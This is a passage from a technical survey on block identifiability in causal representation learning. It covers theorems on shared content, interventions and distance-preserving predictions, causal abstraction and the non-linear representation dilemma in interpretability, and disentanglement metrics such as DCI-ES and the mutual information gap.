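where x and x̃ are the two copies and g is an encoder with one output between 0 and 1 for each content variable. The squared distance is small when the two copies get the same readings. An encoder could achieve that by giving every picture in the world the same reading, so the objective also rewards entropy H, which is largest when the readings spread evenly over their range.

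The theorem assumes that a diffeomorphism maps the factors to pictures and that the density of the factors is positive almost everywhere. It also assumes that each style variable has some chance of changing between copies, and that it can change to any value close to its current one.

1. A perfect encoder exists. It reads off the content and stretches the values until they fill their range evenly, which makes the distance zero and the entropy as large as possible. Any other encoder that minimises the objective must therefore achieve both as well.
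2. Suppose that one reading depended on a style variable such as colour, even for a few pictures. Small changes of colour would then change the reading for those pictures. Such changes occur in the data with positive probability, so the average distance would be above zero, which contradicts the first step.
3. The readings therefore depend on content alone. A smooth map that spreads the content evenly over a cube of the same dimension cannot give two different contents the same reading, so it is invertible.

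*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the kind of leak that the second step excludes, in which the first reading is the content plus the square of the style. Two pictures that both have content 2 but have styles 1 and 2 get readings of 3 and 6, so training on matched pairs would expose the leak.

The theorem protects only the content group, so content can still leak into any style variables the encoder has. For example, those variables may store the style plus the square of the content, and the content readings of the two copies would still agree. The theorem also requires the researcher to know the number of content variables, and it guarantees nothing about h except that it is invertible.

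One pair of copies gives one content block, and that block may be large. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, get smaller blocks by using more views, each of which may depend on only some of the factors. An X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test of the same patient are views of this kind. Their running example has six factors and four views:

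| View | Factors behind it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

Views 1 and 2 share factors 1, 2, 3 and 5. Adding view 3 reduces the shared factors to 1, 2 and 3, and all four views share only 1 and 2. Yao and colleagues proved that the factors shared by any such set of views are identifiable up to a diffeomorphism, using much the same objective as before. Applying this result directly would require separate training for each of the 11 possible sets of two or more views. A further theorem allows one encoder per view, with on/off switches that select the variables belonging to each shared block. Training turns on as many switches as possible while keeping the selected variables in agreement across views, so the number of factors behind each view must be known beforehand, but the block sizes need not be.

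The overlap of two identifiable blocks is always identifiable. The rest of either block is identifiable too if it is statistically independent of the overlap. In the example, removing factors 1 and 2 from the block {1, 2, 3} leaves factor 3, which is identifiable by itself if it is independent of the other two. Isolating a single factor is useful because D2 follows from invertibility when a block has only one continuous variable. Factors 1 and 2 always stay together because every view contains both.

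*Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) has a similar theorem for the factors shared by each subset of modalities (kinds of data, such as images and text). The theorem allows shared factors to influence factors specific to one modality, but not the reverse.

### Mechanisms that change

In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about what changes, whereas matched views identify what stays the same. Their data consist of one collection of pictures made under ordinary conditions and several others, each made after an intervention on some of the factors. An intervention here only has to change a factor's distribution given its direct causes. It need not fix the factor at a chosen value, and the researcher need not know which factors it affected. The active block contains every factor that at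 least one of the interventions affects.

The theorem relies on scores. The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log density, ∇ log p(z), which points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. The score difference for intervention k compares the density q⁽ᵏ⁾ after the intervention with the ordinary density p:

d⁽ᵏ⁾(z) = ∇ log q⁽ᵏ⁾(z) − ∇ log p(z).

A causal model's joint density is a product of terms, one for each factor given its direct causes. The terms that the intervention did not change cancel in the subtraction, so only the affected factors and their direct causes can have nonzero entries in d⁽ᵏ⁾.

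Take three factors with Gaussian noise of unit variance. Size z₁ averages 0, brightness z₂ averages whatever the size is (larger objects are brighter), and position z₃ is unrelated to either. Intervention A raises the average size to 1. Intervention B cuts the link, so that brightness averages 0 at every size. Working out the gradients gives

d⁽ᴬ⁾ = (1, 0, 0) and d⁽ᴮ⁾ = (z₁ − z₂, −z₁, 0).

The entry for position is zero in both, and the active block is {size, brightness}.

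The theorem places two conditions on the set of interventions. One is *ancestral closure*, which requires the active block to contain the direct causes of all its members. The example satisfies this condition, but it would not with intervention B alone. The active block would then be {brightness}, but the score difference d⁽ᴮ⁾ also has a nonzero entry for size, which is outside the block. Closure ensures that the score differences are zero outside the active block.

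*Collective rank diversity* means that, for almost every z, the score differences point in as many independent directions as the active block has factors. The example has two factors and two independent directions, except where z₁ = 0. A single intervention that made both changes would give only one direction. A block of five factors therefore needs at least five interventions, although each may affect several factors.

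Researchers can estimate score differences from the pictures, for example by training classifiers to tell the collections apart, and convert them into score differences for the latent variables. They then look for an encoder and decoder that rebuild the pictures perfectly and confine the nonzero entries of these latent score differences to as many latent variables as the active block has factors. By the theorem, these latent variables are a diffeomorphism of the active block.

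To see why, suppose that an encoder mixes position into the size variable, so that M₁ = z₁ + z₃, M₂ = z₂ and M₃ = z₃. Size is then M₁ − M₃, so a change in the distribution of size also affects the score entry for M₃. The score difference for intervention A becomes (1, 0, −1). Three latent variables now have nonzero entries, but the constraint allows only two, so it excludes this encoder. Rank diversity extends the argument to the general case, because it ensures that if a latent variable outside the chosen group helped to determine any active factor, its entries could not cancel for every intervention.

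The opposite mixture, with M₁ = z₁, M₂ = z₂ and M₃ = z₃ + z₁, passes because the score difference for A is again (1, 0, 0). A person could safely name the first two variables together "size and brightness", but "position" would be a bad name for the third. D1 holds for the active block but may fail for the variables outside it.

Earlier theorems for nonlinear data recovered individual variables, but they needed interventions that affected one factor at a time, removed its dependence on its direct causes and came in matched pairs. Acartürk and colleagues drop these requirements. They still assume independent samples and a known number of latent variables, though their test on videos of a simulated robot arm violates both assumptions. They also compare their result with a 2023 theorem by Ahuja and colleagues, which requires a polynomial function from factors to observations and interventions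 that make the ranges of the factors independent. Under those stricter conditions, the 2023 theorem recovers each block up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift).

With too few interventions, some latent variables still cannot be separated. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) gives the example of two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance that no intervention affects. Rotating the pair leaves the distribution of every dataset unchanged, so the data cannot be used to tell the two factors apart.

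### Predictions that preserve distances

Hua and colleagues get a much smaller ambiguity by making stronger assumptions about how the world changes over time. They start from LeJEPA, a method that trains an encoder without a decoder. It gives related observations, such as successive video frames, similar readings while keeping the readings as a whole Gaussian. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, studied this method for independent Gaussian factors that drift according to

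z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between one moment and the next.

Any reading with mean zero and unit variance can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are their shares of the variance, the correlation between successive readings is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

With ρ = 0.9, the correlation between successive readings is 0.9 for a purely linear reading, 0.81 for a purely quadratic one and 0.73 for a purely cubic one. Keeping successive readings as similar as possible therefore leaves only the linear part. Since the readings must also be uncorrelated and have unit variance, M = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection and so preserves all distances between points.

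A rotation of the whole representation can still turn every reading into a blend of position, colour and lighting. Hua and colleagues therefore add matched pairs, which share an invariant block z_H and differ in a variant block z_L. Write the rotation in four parts:

M_H = A₁₁z_H + A₁₂z_L and M_L = A₂₁z_H + A₂₂z_L.

For a matched pair, the two values of M_H differ by A₁₂ times the change in z_L. Training requires this difference to be zero. If the changes across the pairs cover every direction in the variant block, A₁₂ must be zero. M_H is then a rotation or reflection of z_H, so it has the same length as z_H. Because Q preserves lengths, z_H cannot contribute to M_L, and A₂₁ must also be zero. This rules out leaks in both directions, which the theorems on shared content and changed mechanisms do not.

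The pairs have to vary enough that no combination of the changing variables stays fixed. If the camera angle and the lighting always changed together in a fixed proportion, some combination of the two would never change, and the encoder could treat it as invariant. The guarantee weakens gradually as the data become less informative. If the mean squared disagreement within pairs is ε and the changes in the least varied direction have a mean square of μ, the size of A₁₂ is at most √(ε/μ). When ε is 0.01, this bound is 0.1 if μ is 1 and 0.2 if μ is 0.25.

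The Gaussian assumption is harder to relax. Klindt and colleagues proved that among worlds with independent factors, additive noise and the same distribution at every moment, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery. For other distributions in this class, they report that a factor can be recovered up to a function that always rises or always falls. That would still satisfy D2 for a single variable. Assuming independence is restrictive, though, because properties like foot length and body height are correlated.

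*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) removes even the rotation ambiguity. No test of the latent distribution can detect a rotated Gaussian, so the method uses information about which observed variables each latent variable affects. If position affects one set of observed variables and colour another, rotating the two factors into blends makes each blend affect both sets. Choosing the rotation with the fewest dependencies between latent and observed variables recovers the individual factors up to order and sign, provided that no two factors affect exactly the same set and that their effects do not cancel. The first condition probably fails for position in dSprites when the observed variables are pixels, because moving the shape either horizontally or vertically can alter almost any pixel.

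### Could a person anticipate the remaining map?

The table compares what each theorem assumes with the ambiguity that it leaves.

| Theorem | Main assumptions | Remaining ambiguity | Could a person anticipate the map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear independent component analysis | Linear mixing, independent sources, at most one Gaussian | Reordering and rescaling | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | Gaussian factors known up to a rotation, each affecting a different set of observed variables | Reordering and sign | Yes |
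| Independent subspace analysis | Linear mixing, independent groups | Reordering of groups, orthogonal map inside each | Probably, in small groups |
| Hua and colleagues | Gaussian drift, matched pairs that vary in every variant direction | Orthogonal map inside each block | Probably, in small blocks |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial observations, suitable interventions | Affine map inside each block | Probably, in small blocks |
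| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Pairs with the same content, every style variable able to change | Any invertible map of the content | Only if the block has one variable |
| Yao and colleagues | Several views with overlapping factors | Any diffeomorphism of each shared block | Only if the block has one variable |
| Acartürk and colleagues | Ancestral closure, collective rank diversity, perfect rebuilding | Any diffeomorphism of the active block | Only if the block has one variable |

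One way to compare the ambiguities is to count the examples a person would need to resolve each one. For a block of two variables, two well-chosen examples determine a rotation or reflection, and three determine an affine map. In a block of twenty, every reading may be a weighted sum of twenty factors, which a computer can calculate easily but a person can't work out mentally. For a general diffeomorphism, no number of examples is enough. Buchholz and colleagues show that in three or more dimensions, even a diffeomorphism that preserves volume can send any finite list of distinct points to any other such list. However many readings a person has seen, some map agrees with all of them but gives an unexpected reading for the next picture.

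This gap can be large. For example, a block might store an object's horizontal and vertical position but rotate each point about the origin by 5r² radians, where r is the point's distance from the origin. This map is a diffeomorphism, like the rotation by 10r² radians that only the simulatability requirement excluded, so it satisfies block identifiability.

| True position | Rotation | Readings |
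|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 286° | (0.28, −0.96) |
| (1.1, 0) | 347° | (1.07, −0.25) |
| (2, 0) | three full turns and 66° | (0.82, 1.83) |

Nobody who had seen the first two rows could guess the third. Yet the readings depend on position alone, so D1 holds perfectly.

Training on matched copies would not remove such a twist, because both copies have the same position and so get the same twisted readings. The twist need not change the entropy either. Buchholz and colleagues describe rotations whose angle varies with the radius and falls to zero before the edge of the range, and these keep a uniform distribution exactly uniform. The twist also passes the test on score differences, since it stays inside the active block.

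The theorem in *SplitJEPA* does exclude the twist. The first two positions in the table are 0.1 apart, but their readings are 1.06 apart, and an objective that keeps successive readings close would penalise this heavily. The twist turns every point about the origin, but points at different distances from it turn by different amounts and so move relative to one another, which means the twist isn't a rotation of the plane.

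The theorems therefore guarantee D1 for the blocks they cover but mostly leave D2 open. The exceptions are blocks with one variable and theorems that recover a block up to a linear or affine map. Even in these cases, the way the data were collected determines the blocks, and a person may find the grouping odd. For example, if a program changes only the colours of pictures, the shape of a nose and the position of a cloud both count as content and end up in the same block.

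A block can be useful even when the map inside it is unpredictable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) studies models in which each concept is a function of one block, and setting the whole block sets the concept. The paper proves that invertible maps inside blocks preserve this arrangement, as long as the translation between blocks and concepts is updated to match. Transformations that mix blocks break it in at least some cases. A program with the formula for the twist could therefore move the object anywhere by changing both variables together. But a person who adjusts one variable by hand may not move the object in the intended direction. With the object at (1, 0), adding 0.1 to the first variable moves it down by about 0.25 and hardly sideways.

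## Concepts that cause one another, and why the map must be restricted

A drawing program can change a shape's position without changing its colour, but many concepts are not independent. Heating a piece of metal, for example, also changes its colour. People know about this link, and it is part of what "temperature" means to them, so they would hesitate to give that name to a latent variable that could rise without changing the colour variable.

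Block alignment still applies here, because it allows blocks of factors to cause one another. In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso give the example of an encoder that stores the temperature of a metal object twice, in Celsius (M₁) and in Fahrenheit (M₃), and its colour once (M₂), so the latent blocks are {M₁, M₃} and {M₂}. In the table, a rendering program can heat the metal or tint it directly, and the colour is an invented redness score from 0 to 1.

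| Intervention | M₁ (Celsius) | M₃ (Fahrenheit) | M₂ (redness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 68 | 0.0 |
| heat to 800 °C | 800 | 1,472 | 0.6 |
| tint to 0.3 | 20 | 68 | 0.3 |
| heat to 800 °C and tint to 0.3 | 800 | 1,472 | 0.3 |

Heating changes all three variables, because the colour depends on the temperature. Tinting changes only M₂, since colour does not cause temperature. When the program sets both, M₂ depends on the tint alone.

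Proposition 4 of the paper generalises this. If a representation is block-aligned and somebody sets one block of factors, interventions on the other factors cannot affect the corresponding latent block. Different settings of the factor block also give different average readings. The first claim follows from D1, since each latent block depends only on its own factors and noise. The second follows from D2, since an invertible map cannot give two settings the same average. In symbols,

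p(M | do(G_I ← g_I)) = E[p(M | G)],

where the average is over the factors G as they are after the intervention on the block G_I. The causal link operates among the factors, and the encoder then translates the outcome. M₁ does not have to cause M₂ for M₂ to change when the metal heats up.

Marconato and colleagues conclude that a person can still name the variables in this general case, as long as not too many factors change at once. But the proposition covers only changes to the factors, so it cannot be used to predict what will happen if someone edits M₁ inside the network.

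### Two routes to the same result

Predicting the effect of an edit requires a causal model of the latent variables themselves. A causal abstraction relates two causal models, usually a detailed one and a coarser one. Each intervention in the detailed model has a counterpart in the coarse one, and the two have matching results. Zaghw and colleagues write this as

τ(Solve(Lᴵ)) = Solve(H^ω(I)).

Here L is the detailed model, H is the coarse one, and I is an intervention on L. The map ω translates interventions, τ translates states, and Solve gives the states that satisfy all of a model's rules. When L describes latent variables and H describes human concepts, τ maps the latent variables to the concepts.

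Marconato and colleagues use a translation in the opposite direction. Their map β takes the person's concepts H to the latent variables M, and it has to be block-aligned. The machine's causal model is an aligned causal abstraction of the person's if, for every intervention on the concepts,

β(p(H | do(H_I ← h_I))) = p(M | do(M_J ← m_J)),

where M_J are the latent variables that correspond to the concepts H_I, and m_J is the translation of h_I. On the left, somebody intervenes on the concepts, the consequences follow there, and β translates the result. On the right, β translates the intervention first, and the consequences follow among the latent variables.

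The paper's counterexample shows that alignment alone does not make the two sides equal. Suppose M₁ copies the temperature and M₂ copies the redness, so β is perfectly aligned. In the person's causal model, temperature causes colour, but the machine's model has no link from M₁ to M₂. The metal is initially grey at 20 °C, and the intervention sets its temperature to 800 °C.

- **Intervene, then translate.** The redness rises to 0.6 because of the heat, and β gives M₁ = 800 and M₂ = 0.6.
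- **Translate, then intervene.** Somebody sets M₁ to 800. M₂ does not depend on M₁, so it stays at 0.0.

The machine's model therefore describes metal at 800 °C that is still grey. If the machine computed M₂ from M₁ as the person's model computes colour from temperature, both routes would give 0.6. Marconato and colleagues conclude that alignment is necessary but may not be sufficient for a person to transfer names successfully when the two causal graphs differ greatly.

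This kind of mismatch is probably common. An ordinary encoder computes the variables of its last layer in parallel, so overwriting one leaves the others unchanged. When a radiologist edits "bone spur" in a standard concept bottleneck model, the predicted grade changes but the value for narrowed joint space does not, even if the radiologist would expect it to change along with "bone spur".

Variables in the same block also have to be edited together. If someone sets M₁ to 800 and leaves M₃ at 68, the pair doesn't correspond to any temperature.

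### Which changes preserve the concepts

Invertible changes within blocks preserve a causal abstraction built on those blocks, but Zaghw and colleagues prove that every invertible change that mixes blocks breaks at least one such abstraction.

Their example of a harmful change has two binary variables, X₁ and X₂, each representing one concept. Suppose we replace X₁ with Y₁, which is 1 when exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is 1, and keep Y₂ = X₂. This loses no information, because X₁ is 1 exactly when Y₁ and Y₂ differ. But Y₁ alone doesn't determine the first concept, and setting X₁ to 0 now requires copying the current value of Y₂ into Y₁ rather than setting Y₁ to a fixed value.

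A change that mixes blocks may still leave particular concepts unchanged. For example, the blocks could be {X₁, X₂} and {X₃, X₄}, with each concept being whether the two variables in its block differ. Flipping both X₁ and X₂ whenever X₃ is 1 mixes the blocks, but it does not change whether X₁ and X₂ differ.

The theorem restricts which variables may mix but does not limit how complicated the mixing inside a block may be. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* notes that earlier definitions of causal abstraction do not limit this complexity either, so a causal abstraction may exist even if no user could understand the translation. Unrestricted translations also raise a problem that does not depend on users.

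### Any algorithm can match any network

Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, meaning a small causal model with named intermediate variables. They look for a reversible map φ that turns the activations of each layer into the same number of latent variables, and they assign a separate group of these to each variable in the algorithm. This φ runs from the machine's side towards the human's. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that satisfies five assumptions:

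- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it without a tie.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own place in the right order, with at least one place per layer left over.
- The network solves the task correctly on every input.

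The match covers interventions that insert values computed from real inputs, the kind researchers normally test. The paper treats the assumptions as reasonable in practice. It proves, for instance, that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers (the usual architecture of language models) with random initial weights, if rounding errors are ignored. The third can fail in theory, because some language models may be unable to produce every word in their vocabulary.

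The proof constructs φ one layer at a time.

1. Since the inputs are countable, only countably many activation patterns occur. φ gives each pattern its own number in every latent variable, like a serial number. A lookup table can then turn any one latent variable into the value of any algorithm variable computed up to that layer.
2. An intervention replaces the serial number in one latent variable with the serial number from another input. This usually creates a combination that no input produces by itself, so the first step has not yet tied it to any activations.
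3. The algorithm prescribes an output for each new combination. Because the network is continuous, a whole region of activation patterns leads to that output, and φ can pair the combination with an unused pattern there. The region has uncountably many patterns, but there are only countably many combinations. The patterns therefore never run out, and φ remains reversible.

In effect, φ contains the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting, because constructing φ requires complete knowledge of the network and the interventions.

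Requiring φ to be smooth would not solve the problem for a finite set of inputs. Buchholz and colleagues showed that in three or more dimensions, a diffeomorphism can still send a finite list of points to chosen places.

### Matching networks that have learned nothing

The theorem does not guarantee that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one, measuring success by interchange-intervention accuracy. In one of their tasks, the network receives four inputs, each a list of four numbers, and must decide whether the statements "the first two inputs are equal" and "the last two inputs are equal" are both true or both false. One hypothesis is that the network first works out whether each statement is true and then compares the results.

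Suppose that in a base input the first two lists are equal and the last two are not, so the answer is "false". In a second input, the first two lists differ. The researcher replaces the latent variables assigned to the first statement in the base run with those from the second run, converts the result back into activations with φ⁻¹, and completes the base run. In the algorithm, the same swap makes both statements false, so the answer becomes "true". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in a held-out test set for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

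The network had three layers of 16 units and solved the task with over 99% accuracy. For each algorithm, the researchers trained φ on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000. They compared three kinds of map: one that used the units as they were, an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection of the activations), and a reversible neural network.

Accuracy fell substantially in the third layer with orthogonal maps, which would suggest that the two statements are harder to find there. But it was nearly perfect in all three layers with reversible neural networks, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

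For one algorithm, which copies the first list and computes the answer from the copy in a single step, accuracy stayed near 50% with every map. The reversible network scored at most 55% even on its own training swaps, but it scored over 99% on them when there were only 1,000. Sutter and colleagues infer that their φ was too small to represent the complicated function in the proof. The limits of a particular φ can therefore be mistaken for a property of the network under study.

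They also tested language models on indirect object identification. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the model should complete the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The tests used four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but the researchers found maps for all four. With random weights, every model reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. The two smallest scored lower after training than before.

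The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible network matched it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. A four-layer network did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers matched perfectly only as training went on, and orthogonal maps came close only once the model was fully trained. Training seems to make the relevant information accessible to simpler maps, which a single score from the most powerful map would not show.

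Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss information that a network stores non-linearly, but an unrestricted map can find an algorithm in a network that does not implement it. The linear maps' scores followed the model's own performance more closely, which tempted the researchers to prefer them, but they could not justify this preference formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

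### What this means for D2

Every φ in these experiments was invertible, as D2 requires, yet many produced a match for networks that could not do the task. D2 also requires simulatability, which would exclude the lookup table in the proof because a person could not follow it. Simulatability therefore limits the complexity of φ as well as making explanations understandable. Without some such limit, a match between blocks and concepts is weak evidence about the network.

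The problem is most serious for post-hoc explainers, which use a further map to extract concepts from the activations. D2 restricts the map from the person's concepts to the extracted ones, but not the extraction itself. A powerful extractor could therefore do most of the computation and still produce perfectly aligned concepts. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* treats extraction as a matter of faithfulness and calls an invertible extractor "a solid basis for faithfulness". Such an extractor preserves all the information in the activations, but the randomly initialised Pythia models show that it can also add a computation that the network never learned.

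Limiting the map to what people can follow would also differ from limiting it based on evidence. Requiring the map to be an orthogonal matrix is stricter than allowing any reversible neural network, but nobody could mentally apply an orthogonal matrix that mixes hundreds of activations.

### Candidates for a limit

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect that concepts are stored linearly, and otherwise some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity. They do not propose a general limit. They also compare the problem to an older dispute about probes, classifiers trained to read a concept from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed subtracting what a probe could memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring the information needed to describe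 the probe, but never agreed on a solution.

Many researchers still restrict φ to linear maps. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the standard method, distributed alignment search, as learning an orthogonal matrix and matching each concept to a subspace of the rotated activations. This excludes the lookup table, but it may also exclude real structure, since language models appear to store some concepts, such as the days of the week, on a circle. Zaghw and colleagues instead propose a structural limit that keeps the blocks separate once they are fixed, but a flexible φ can still choose the latent variables before anyone defines the blocks.

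Another option is to test the map on new material. In the main language experiment, the test sentences were new, but their names could also appear in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer match the random network, even with complex maps. They could still match the trained network, perfectly when the map was a reversible neural network and fairly well when it was orthogonal. This test distinguishes the two networks without measuring the map's complexity. But it was an additional experiment on one model and one task, and the random network had already passed a test on new sentences, so a researcher would have to know which kind of novelty matters.

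### Which claims the evidence supports

Another response is to keep the method and weaken the conclusion. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should match their claims to the kind of evidence they have. It uses Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case). Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. The paper's example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

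| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Edits here change refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it will work against new ways of evading refusal |
| For one prompt that the model wrongly answered, a different activation would have led to refusal | The edit would have worked on that prompt | The edit would work on other prompts |

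Interchange-intervention accuracy belongs in the second row. A score of 100% is evidence that, on inputs like those tested, edits made through a particular φ change the output as the algorithm predicts, but it does not show that the network runs the algorithm. The conference abstract of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* says that interventions do not necessarily support predictions of a model's behaviour, which is consistent with the failure on new names.

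Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims about model internals from 50 papers. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them, for instance when a paper reported that a component "encodes" a concept after showing only that editing the component had an effect. Their study was a pilot, and they caution that verbs like "encodes" may be a convention of the field.

The paper's identifiability requirement is the closest it comes to restricting the map. Under this requirement, researchers should state which alternative representations their evidence cannot distinguish and check whether the differences matter for the intended use. The paper suggests that steering a model's behaviour may require identifying only blocks of variables, because related concepts can share a subspace. Editing a single piece of knowledge would require identifying individual variables, while a yes-or-no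 classification would need only a representation that is correct up to an affine map. These are proposals, and the paper lists as an open question which guarantee is the weakest that would suffice for steering and editing.

Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a practical task is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the same test and fail later. They are responding to the view, which they attribute to Nanda and colleagues, that researchers should judge interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks. The random language model illustrates their point, since its map scored 100% with familiar names and failed with new ones.

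## How block disentanglement is measured

Most scores for learned representations compare single latent variables with single factors, so a representation can be perfectly aligned in blocks and still score badly. Suppose an encoder stores an object's horizontal position x, vertical position y and size s as

M₁ = (x + y)/√2, M₂ = (x − y)/√2, M₃ = s.

This diagonal encoder measures position along two diagonal axes. Moving the object one unit to the right always adds 0.71 to both M₁ and M₂, so the blocks {M₁, M₂} and {M₃} satisfy D1 and, for most people, probably D2. A mixed encoder does the same to x and s instead:

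M₁ = (x + s)/√2, M₂ = y, M₃ = (x − s)/√2.

The mixed encoder violates D1 with the same blocks, because each block depends on both position and size. A block disentanglement score should be high for the diagonal encoder and low for the mixed one.

### DCI and the importance matrix

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores that Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the calculation, which begins with a regressor that predicts every factor from all the latent variables. Entry Rᵢⱼ of the importance matrix is latent variable i's share of the total importance in predicting factor j, so each column adds up to 1. In a linear regressor, the shares come from the sizes of the coefficients.

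Disentanglement concerns the rows. Dividing a row by its sum gives proportions Pᵢⱼ, and the row's score is

Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ), where H(Pᵢ) = −Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

and K is the number of factors. H is the entropy of the row. It is 0 if the variable helps to predict one factor only and 1 if it is equally important for all of them.

For the diagonal encoder, x = (M₁ + M₂)/√2 and y = (M₁ − M₂)/√2, so M₁ and M₂ are equally important for each coordinate.

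| Latent variable | x | y | Size | Row score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.37 |
| M₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.37 |
| M₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the first two rows has an entropy of log₃ 2, or 0.63. The overall score weights each row by its total importance, which is the same for all three rows here, so D is (0.37 + 0.37 + 1)/3 = 0.58. The mixed encoder's matrix contains the same numbers in different places, and its D is also 0.58.

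Repeating the calculation by block gives the two encoders different scores. In the diagonal encoder, {M₁, M₂} matters only for position and {M₃} only for size, so both blocks and the encoder as a whole score 1. In the mixed encoder, {M₁, M₂} has a total importance of 1.5 for position and 0.5 for size, which gives a score of 0.19. {M₃} has an importance of 0.5 for each, which gives 0, and the weighted average is 0.13. Averaging the importances within a block instead of adding them would change this figure, but perfect separation gives 1 either way.

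Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, and is 1 if every factor needs only one latent variable. An encoder that stores an angle as its cosine and sine, with size in a third variable, can have perfect disentanglement, because each variable encodes only one factor. Its completeness is only 0.68, because the angle is split across two variables. Informativeness is 1 minus the regressor's average error, so it shows whether the representation contains the factors.

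### Ease of use

Informativeness depends on how powerful the regressor is. A large network might recover the factors from raw pixels, but that would not make the pixels a good representation. Eastwood and colleagues therefore added explicitness (E) and size (S) to form DCI-ES.

To compute explicitness, a researcher trains a series of regressors of increasing capacity κ₁, …, κ_T, for instance decision trees of increasing depth, and plots the error of each. Let A be the area between this curve and the lowest error that the representation achieves. Then

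E = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓᵇ − ℓ*)],

where ℓᵇ is the error of a simple baseline, such as always guessing the average, and ℓ* is the best possible error. If the simplest regressor already does as well as any other, A is zero and E is 1.

For example, the trees might have depths 1 to 5, with a baseline error of 1 and a best possible error of 0. If the errors are 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, the area is 0.3 and E is 0.85. If they are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the area is 1.65 and E is 0.18. Both representations contain everything about the factor, but the second is much harder to use because it needs deeper trees to predict the factor without error.

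Size is S = K/L, the number of factors divided by the number of latent variables. It should be reported with the other scores because larger representations tend to be easier to use. On photographs with seven factors, Eastwood and colleagues found an explicitness of 0.71 for an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together) with seven latent variables and 0.93 for one with 500.

The pattern of scores can show what kind of mixing has occurred. If I and E are both 1 and the simplest regressor is linear, the representation recovers the factors up to an invertible linear map. If D and C are also 1, and the factors and latent variables all have the same scale, it recovers them up to order and sign. The diagonal encoder has I = E = 1 and D = 0.58, which correctly indicates linear mixing. But the mixed encoder has the same scores, so the scores do not show whether the mixing stays inside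 a block.

### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed a score that needs no regressor. Mutual information I(M; G) is the amount, in bits, by which learning M reduces uncertainty about G. For each factor, the mutual information gap compares the most informative latent variable with the runner-up:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(M₍₁₎; Gₖ) − I(M₍₂₎; Gₖ)] / H(Gₖ),

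where M₍₁₎ and M₍₂₎ are the two variables with the most information about Gₖ. Dividing by H(Gₖ), the factor's own uncertainty, keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose x and y are independent and uniformly distributed over the same symmetrical range. In the diagonal encoder, M₁ and M₂ are then equally informative about x, and also about y, so the gaps for x and y are both zero. Size has a gap of 1, so the overall score is 0.33.

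Chen and colleagues deliberately subtract the runner-up to guard against rotated factors and against several variables carrying the same factor, both of which block alignment allows. The encoder described earlier, which stores a metal's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, would have a gap of zero for temperature, even though anyone could read it from either variable.

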